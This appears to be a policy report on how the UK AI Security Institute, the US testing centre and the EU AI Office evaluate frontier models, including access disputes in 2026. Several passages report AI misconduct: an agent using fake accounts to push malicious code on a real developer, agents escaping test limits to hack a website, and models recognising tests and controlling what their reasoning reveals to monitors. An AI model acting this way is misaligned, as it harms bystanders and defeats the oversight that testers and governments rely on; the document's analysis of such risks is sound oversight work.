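In 2023 the British government built a staff to test frontier models, which none of the four US bodies does itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on new models, often before release, and reports the results to ministers. No law requires developers to give AISI access to their models, so it depends on them to do so voluntarily.

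### Origin and place in government

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. His government set up a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November 2023 Sunak announced a permanent AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became part of the institute. A Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

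AISI is a directorate of a government department and has no founding law, so ministers can reorganise or close it without a vote in Parliament. In December 2026 its website still listed it under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, although the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works from the Cabinet Office and a newer business department. AISI answers to the government, and Parliament has no equivalent institute. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised to keep both Houses updated on the institute's work, but that promise does not bind his successors.

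The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well funded for a body of its kind. In mid-2026 it reported funding of £66 million a year, which is in the same range as the CBO's budget, and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say in its announcement how much of this would go to AISI.

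### Expertise and capture

More than 100 of AISI's staff are technical specialists, many from AI companies and universities. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 the institute advertised jobs for researchers and engineers at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a civil service salary and a technical allowance. This is high for a British official, but leading AI companies pay much more.

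British departments normally have to recruit through open competition, which can take months. The Civil Service Commission enforces that rule and can allow exceptions. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite the lower pay, citing the Commission's work on urgent and specialist recruitment.

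People who have worked for frontier developers know how those companies train and test models, and which results they might prefer to leave out. Because these people may also have friends there or hope to return, and because AISI needs the same companies to supply their next models, the exchange of favours that Tirole described is a real risk.

Some of the politicians and advisers around AISI have since taken roles at Anthropic. Sunak became a senior adviser to the company in 2025. The committee that reviews former ministers' jobs noted in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as prime minister. A year later Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter to Narayan, *AI safety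 and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest.

Neither appointment shows that AISI has softened a finding, but its staff can see that such jobs exist. If the government refused to hire from industry, it would have few people able to run the tests. A better way to limit the risk of capture is to control what staff may do after they leave and to let others check their results.

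### How a pre-deployment evaluation runs

A pre-deployment evaluation starts when a developer agrees to give AISI early access to a model. The company normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets AISI's staff send it requests. The staff give it sets of tasks and compare its scores with those of earlier models. In a cyber test, for example, the model may get hacking tools and a simulated network to break into, while software records each step. Other testers write prompts to try to get past the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with dangerous requests. AISI also studies whether models behave as intended and whether they could evade human control. It publishes its testing software, Inspect, which evaluators in several countries use.

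*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), by AISI and its American counterpart, is one of the few evaluations published in detail. The two institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. The model succeeded at 36% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, compared with 29% for the best older model. The American testers got past the safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. Anthropic received the findings before it released the model in October 2024, and the institutes published them four weeks after the release. The institutes warned that their time and resources were limited, so longer testing might have found more.

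Developers have sometimes given AISI much more than ordinary access. OpenAI described one case in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (2025). From May 2025, AISI tried to defeat the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards and a variant of the model that did not refuse harmful requests. It also turned off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. The two teams sometimes met daily. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, retraining filters and changing how it enforced its rules.

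A court can make a company hand over a model, but it can't easily compel this kind of cooperation, in which the company's engineers explain how the safeguards work or build special versions for testing. The drawback of voluntary access is that a company can be more open on subjects where it wants help, such as stopping outsiders from misusing its products, than on its own conduct.

According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the science department's annual report for 2025–26 says that AISI's pre-deployment evaluations identified dozens of vulnerabilities. A count like this mixes serious vulnerabilities with minor ones and does not show how many the developers fixed. The developers might also have found some of them without AISI, though perhaps only after release.

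AISI's evaluations can lead the government to act even when it cannot restrict a model, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April 2026 AISI found that Mythos was substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Two ministers used this evidence from the government's own staff in a letter to business leaders on April 15, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They warned that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise, and told businesses to improve their defences. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

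The tests can also be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, took sustained action against real people during one of its cyber evaluations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that one agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that AISI could resume most evaluation activity.

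### The interruption of September and October 2026

While AISI was repairing its procedures, it also lost access to some new models. The US government had been tightening control over them for months. In the summer it temporarily banned exports of an earlier generation of Mythos, and by July it was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

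OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first week of September, and AISI tested it that week. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at about the same time, but only to a set of US organisations. Jones reported on September 9 that Anthropic had not submitted the model to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). Anthropic's announcement said it was working with the US government to extend access to other countries. The Cabinet Office replied only that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic.

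The same day, Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the missing model in the House of Commons. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people in Britain feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations that day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new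 frontier model.

A British official confirmed the report on September 25. Anthropic appeared to have complied, but both it and OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to the three models launched that week.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | AISI's early access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3 | Tested in launch week |
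| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | First week of September | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 22 | Reportedly none |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (OpenAI) | September 22 | Not confirmed |

For the next two weeks AISI had no public assurance that it would see another American model before release. On October 9 Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called the change a sign of a softer stance. The next day the British government announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

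The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports, on September 24 and October 11. AISI had lacked access to Mythos 5.1 since its release, so the gap lasted at least five weeks. The institute had paused its most dangerous cyber tests for much of September, so it lost less cyber testing than it otherwise would have, but it still lost the chance to examine other risks before launch.

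AISI could keep asking for the models, and British ministers could raise the matter with Washington, but it could not sue for access, as the GAO may try to do, or make a company wait. Once a company sold a model to the public, AISI could test it like any other customer, without the special versions and technical help that made the 2025 work with OpenAI useful. Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected US organisations, so AISI could not test it even as a customer. The institute's experts were as skilled as before, but the access factor in *E* fell to zero for Mythos 5.1.

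The companies held back because another government, with far more power over them, asked them to. This differs from the cause in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a developer stops sharing information when an informed overseer might overrule it. British ministers had no power to stop these releases, so the companies had little to fear from AISI's findings. An agreement between AISI and a company offers no protection against a request from another government, however good the relationship.

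A British law compelling access would have partly helped. The White House had only made a request, and a company with a legal duty to AISI would have had a good reason to refuse it. A law would also have made it clear whether companies were complying, whereas in September ministers did not publicly confirm which models AISI had missed. But if the US government had turned its request into an order, Anthropic would have had to break American or British law or stop doing business in Britain, and it might well have chosen to leave the smaller market.

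### The letter to the prime minister

In a four-page letter dated November 29, AISI's directors warned the institute's overseer, Prime Minister Andy Burnham, that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months".

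The directors believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were highly uncertain. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

According to the German blog ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), the letter draws on both AISI's tests and the companies' internal data. The figures from Anthropic include an estimate that AI leads 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. AISI can't easily check a number like this, because it describes how a company works, not how a model behaves. So the prime minister still depended partly on the companies for his facts, although he now had experts to tell him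 which facts mattered and how far to trust them.

The blog also reports the letter's warning that companies use their most capable models in-house for months before outside testers get access. Pre-release testing comes too late to prevent harm from this internal use. By the time an evaluation finds that a model is unsafe, the model might already have helped write its successor's code.

Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter on the afternoon of November 30, the day he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of Commons committees. He quoted the letter's main conclusion to the MPs and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. Parliament and the public saw the warning almost as soon as he did, but only because he chose to have it published. If he had kept the letter private, AISI's directors would have had no legal right to send it to Parliament.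 An American inspector general, by contrast, can make an agency head forward an urgent report to Congress within seven days.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. Britain would also use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an agreement, which Burnham called the Manchester Compact. The compact's four aims include openness by developers about risks and checks by independent experts. AISI would publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

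It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on November 28, the day before the letter's date, and AISI had been briefing him. A recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, which he said AI had assisted, also increased the pressure to act. The letter probably gave the announcements more authority and urgency, but the government was already moving in this direction.

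Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but none of the announcements restricted a model or gave the institute a right to test one. If a developer refused, the prime minister would have known more than before but would have had no new power to stop it.

### What the government says about legislation

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. More than two years later, AISI still has no statutory powers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In her letter of September 4, Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the incident.

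The government set out its plans on October 12, the day after the Telegraph's report. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government will "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is already before Parliament, and the wider rules around it. The government will also look at how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and it wants better protection for hospitals and utilities against AI systems that evade human control. The announcement does not propose making developers give AISI their models or letting ministers block a release.

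Narayan (2026) used stronger language in a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promising to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the present task with the creation of Britain's factory inspectorate in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills.

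The comparison also shows a weakness in the government's present arrangement. The 1833 act gave inspectors a legal right to enter working factories, and mill owners who broke its rules could face fines, but there were far too few inspectors. AISI has the staff but must ask developers for access. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can take advantage of either a shortage of inspectors or a lack of legal powers.

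Ministers have reasons to hesitate. A badly drafted duty could lead companies to replace detailed cooperation with the minimum the law requires, and they might launch new models later in Britain or not at all. Most of the leading developers are American, and after the events of September the government may also fear another dispute with Washington. But the voluntary system has failed without any company openly leaving it, and it could fail again at a worse time. The European Union has already given its AI regulator compulsory powers.

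### When models suspect a test

Full legal access would not stop AI systems from becoming harder to oversee. In December 2026 AISI published findings from its pre-deployment tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). The technical report concluded that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

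Developers often oversee an AI agent by having another model read its actions and written reasoning. This becomes less reliable when models can solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, or can control what that reasoning reveals. AISI found that frontier models are getting better at both. The models also often consider that they may be under test, which matters especially to AISI because testing is its main method.

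A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model would behave dangerously when deployed, and that a test would expose a dangerous model 80% of the time. A safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

*0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 4.8%*

Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test four times in five and behaves well whenever it does. The test then exposes it only 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, so the chance that a model which passes is dangerous becomes

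*0.2 × 0.84 / (0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 17.4%*

Passing the test has barely changed the overseer's original estimate of 20%, but an overseer who took the result at face value would think the model more than three times safer than it was. These numbers are invented and describe a bad case. A model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour, and repeated tests give it more chances to make a mistake.

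This uncertainty has already led to a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic. After the August incident, both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models detecting that they were being evaluated. Better training would be a reason to trust the newer models, but test awareness would be a reason to distrust their results.

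More realistic tests can reduce the problem, although AISI learned in August that they can also be dangerous. Testers can also look at a model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in ordinary use. For the most capable models, much of that use takes place inside the companies, and AISI can see the records only if the companies agree to share them.

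## The US government's AI testing centre: funding, publication and White House control

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, also tests frontier models. Like AISI, it depends on developers for early access, but it has far less money. In 2026 the White House reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings, and later arranged for some of the centre's senior officials to report to the president's advisers. Over the same months, the White House influenced which customers could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

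### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily promised to share details of their models with the institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines.

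President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the institute survived. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), he complained that national security had been used as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The Institute for Progress, a think tank, notes that Lutnick also shifted the centre's mandate towards national security risks and foreign AI. The latest name, from autumn 2026, replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for the same technology.

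NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre is the AI industry's main point of contact in government. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and looks for hidden malicious behaviour in models from rival countries.

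The centre's tasks also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Defending the industry abroad may make it awkward for the centre to publish damaging findings about it. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict, because its main mission is economic growth. Some members of Congress have therefore considered moving the centre to another department, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

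No law sets out the centre's duties, although a House committee has approved a bill that would. Until Congress passes such a law, a commerce secretary can change the centre's duties about as easily as Lutnick changed its name.

### Money and staff

Congress allocated the centre $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ provides "up to" $10 million, so the centre could receive less. The centre also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its resources for 2026 to about $15 million.

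Comparisons with Britain vary because some leave out the loan. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put the $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer counted the loan and found that AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. AISI's staff includes over 100 technical specialists, so the American centre probably employs a few dozen people.

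The centre's budget would support a similar number of staff. The Institute for Progress estimates that a senior technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and $15 million for 43, before the centre buys any computing power.

The centre's staff include Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, and Transformer reports that many in Washington consider its technical talent among the best in government. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that such experts could easily earn more in industry. He wanted the centre to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty" and agreed that it needed more resources. Temporary postings would increase the risk of capture, which AISI also faces, because many testers would expect to return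 to industry.

### What developers have agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024, giving NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting of the test results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, and they did not include the other frontier developers.

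On May 5, 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A department spokesperson said the two older agreements had been updated and remained in force, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The centre therefore had agreements with five of the largest American developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

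The terms allow quite deep testing. Developers frequently supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen might still be able to, and a criminal might find a way past the refusal. Testing both versions lets the staff separate what a model can do from how well its safeguards hold. The new agreements also support work in classified settings, where testers can use secret information about weapons or government networks. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through a joint task force.

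None of this gives the centre a right to access models. Developers can decline to submit them, and the centre cannot make developers delay a release or fix a fault. Transformer found that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government had a legal duty to listen to the centre. Later in May the department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation.

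The centre may also be getting less out of its access than AISI does. Transformer reported that the companies' safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from the American centre. The centre may have reported faults privately, so this is weak evidence about its skill. But companies have little reason to hide a vulnerability they have fixed, and the difference is what one would expect from the two budgets.

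### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

The centre can test an open-weight model without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download and run one. In April 2026 the centre tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It published the results on May 1, with enough detail for outsiders to see how it had reached them (CAISI, 2026).

The staff ran the model on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. They first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a set of science questions, to rule out a faulty setup as the cause of any poor result. They then used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The centre had committed to these benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek's model look worst. It also gave the models the same computing allowance within each hacking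 or software test.

The table gives the share of tasks solved on five of the nine.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

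To combine the results, the centre borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have taken tests of different difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))*

The centre finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit all the successes and failures, then converts capability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds were 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

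On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with models only two months old. Without the independent staff's estimate, an official might have concluded from DeepSeek's figures that China had almost caught up.

DeepSeek's model did nearly as well as its American rivals on well-known public tests but much worse on the two that the centre described as held out, meaning that developers should not have been able to train on them. Training on the public questions, or on very similar ones, could produce this pattern. But the held-out tests also measure different skills, and the model did badly too on a hacking benchmark that the centre built from challenges on a university's platform, though the centre estimated that score from only a sample of the tasks. The eight-month figure also depends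 on weighting all five fields equally, and a user who cares only about mathematics would see almost no lag.

The evaluation found that on five of seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model on ability and price. Seven months earlier, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had reported that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on both cost and performance. A centre that simply promoted American industry would have had good reason to leave out the V4 Pro cost result.

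### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was out within days. The department told Mitchell that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Transformer reports instead that the White House removed him four days after he started, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

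Burns's recent work for a frontier developer was a reasonable objection to him, but probably not the main one, since the department knew about that work when it chose him. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall left in July after about three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre while keeping his existing job, according to CyberScoop.

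The centre's staff could conclude from Burns's departure that they might lose their jobs over a past link to the wrong company. The law gave him no fixed term and did not require the president to explain the decision to Congress, although it does require an explanation when he removes an inspector general.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2 Trump signed an order that gave much of the government's work on dangerous models to other agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of two tasks, with a 60-day deadline.

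The three lead agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency that breaks and protects codes, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them.

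The order does not mention the centre. It mentions NIST only as one of several bodies for the lead agencies to consult, and NIST is not among those the NSA's director should consult before designating a model. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

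The NSA was a reasonable choice for the hacking tests. It has far more experience of cyberattacks than NIST, and it can compare a model's abilities with secret techniques that the centre's staff may never have seen. But hacking is only one of the risks the centre examines, and the order did not set up an equivalent process for biological weapons or loss of human control, or provide any new money. The lead agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to report results to Congress or the public.

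The White House discussed a draft of the framework with companies on August 4 and decided not to publish it. Sources told Axios that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, and that it does not clearly define which capabilities or security risks bring a model within its scope. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that various administration officials would conduct the reviews, with no single office responsible. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

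### The halt to publication

On June 9, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The centre would continue to test models and share the results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

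Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. In the letter, published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he accepted that the NSA should help protect the country from dangerous models. But he asked them to let the centre continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and noted that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

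Three weeks later, on July 17, the centre published its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It had finished testing the model on July 8. CAISI (2026) judged the model similar in overall ability to an American model about six months older, and in hacking ability to one about four months older. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks.

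The halt was therefore not total, but the evaluation of GLM-5.2 was still the newest one featured on the centre's main page in late November, although American companies had released several generations of models since June. The exception also fits Budd's argument, because a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses does not embarrass anyone in Washington. If the government publishes findings only about foreign models, the lack of reports on American models may lead readers to conclude that those models have fewer problems.

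National security can justify some secrecy. A report that explained exactly how a model broke into a power company's network would help attackers, and a foreign government might use even a bare score to choose which model to steal. These risks are good reasons to withhold details or delay a report until the developer has fixed a fault, but weaker reasons to withhold everything. In 2024 the centre and AISI published their joint evaluation of a Claude model four weeks after its release, and the GLM-5.2 report described dangerous abilities without giving instructions.

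### Moving towards the White House

On October 12 the news website The Information reported that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. If so, the White House was already helping to run it around the time Burns left.

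The Associated Press reported a looser arrangement on November 8. Two former officials told it that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had lost several staff, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of the move expect it to give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, since the centre played only a marginal part in the biggest decisions of the summer while it reported only through NIST and the Commerce Department. AISI gains influence because its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

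There is less evidence to support the hope of more money. The president's 2027 budget requested $27 million for the centre, but the White House drew up that request before the reported move and before Mythos alarmed officials. Congress would also have to approve the increase.

Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry or the president. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the administration's openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI. The fear of muting has largely come true, because the centre has stopped publishing. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but such a change would be very hard to detect while the reports remain secret. The worry is more serious because the centre's senior officials would now answer to Cairncross, who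 helped silence it.

Whether the move improves oversight depends partly on who the overseer is. If it is the president, the move may raise *E*, the chance that the overseer learns what it needs to know, because the findings pass through fewer people. If it is Congress, *E* probably falls, because members could previously read the centre's public reports and now depend on the White House to tell them what the centre's testers found.

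### Who decides which customers get a model

During the summer the administration also began directly controlling access to models. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because users might be able to get past safeguards on hacking. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

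The government let about 100 approved organisations use Mythos 5 again later that month. According to Fortune (2026), it lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after what Lutnick described as two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

In the same month, Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the launch, but not to start with only about 20 partners and need government approval for each one. It complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports. OpenAI released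 the model to the public on July 9.

In July CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let the government decide which partners received new models from both companies. A White House official denied this and said the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz (2026). This may be legally correct, but OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw two models worldwide, and could hardly have felt free to refuse.

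The White House had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over these releases, though it had little formal authority over AI models. It gained that real authority by using export controls once and relying on requests afterwards.

It is much less clear that the White House knew enough to use this power well. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Yet Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence on the decision, which it described as the outcome of a contest among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, some of whom wanted the models back on sale. The quick reversal could mean that Anthropic fixed a real fault in two weeks, or that the fault had never justified a worldwide shutdown. The government might also have had classified evidence that would settle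 the question.

Outsiders cannot tell good decisions from bad ones by counting the models that a government stops. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. A government that acts on alarming rumours stops 8 of the dangerous models and 36 of the 90 safe ones, so only 18% of the models it stops are dangerous. A government that acts on careful tests also stops 8 dangerous models but only 9 safe ones, so 47% of the models it stops are dangerous. To find out which kind of government they have, people need to see the evidence behind at least some of its decisions.

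Early access to a powerful model helps companies find security flaws and get ahead of competitors. If officials approve one bank and reject another without explanation, the reason might be the second bank's weak security or its lack of connections in Washington. The rejected bank may have no way to challenge the choice, because on paper the government only made a request and the developer made the decision.

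## The EU AI Office: legal powers to demand information and test models

The European Union's AI regulator has the legal right of access that the British and American testing bodies lack. The EU's 2024 AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, demand documents from the developers of advanced models, test the models and call for changes. The Commission does this through its AI Office, and since August 2026 has been able to fine companies that refuse. But the office has far fewer specialists than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and lawyers disagree about whether its powers cover a model that a company is still testing.

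### Who has to comply

The act's rules for models apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. A provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission explains that the company can be based anywhere, so the rules cover OpenAI in California and DeepSeek in China as well as Mistral in France.

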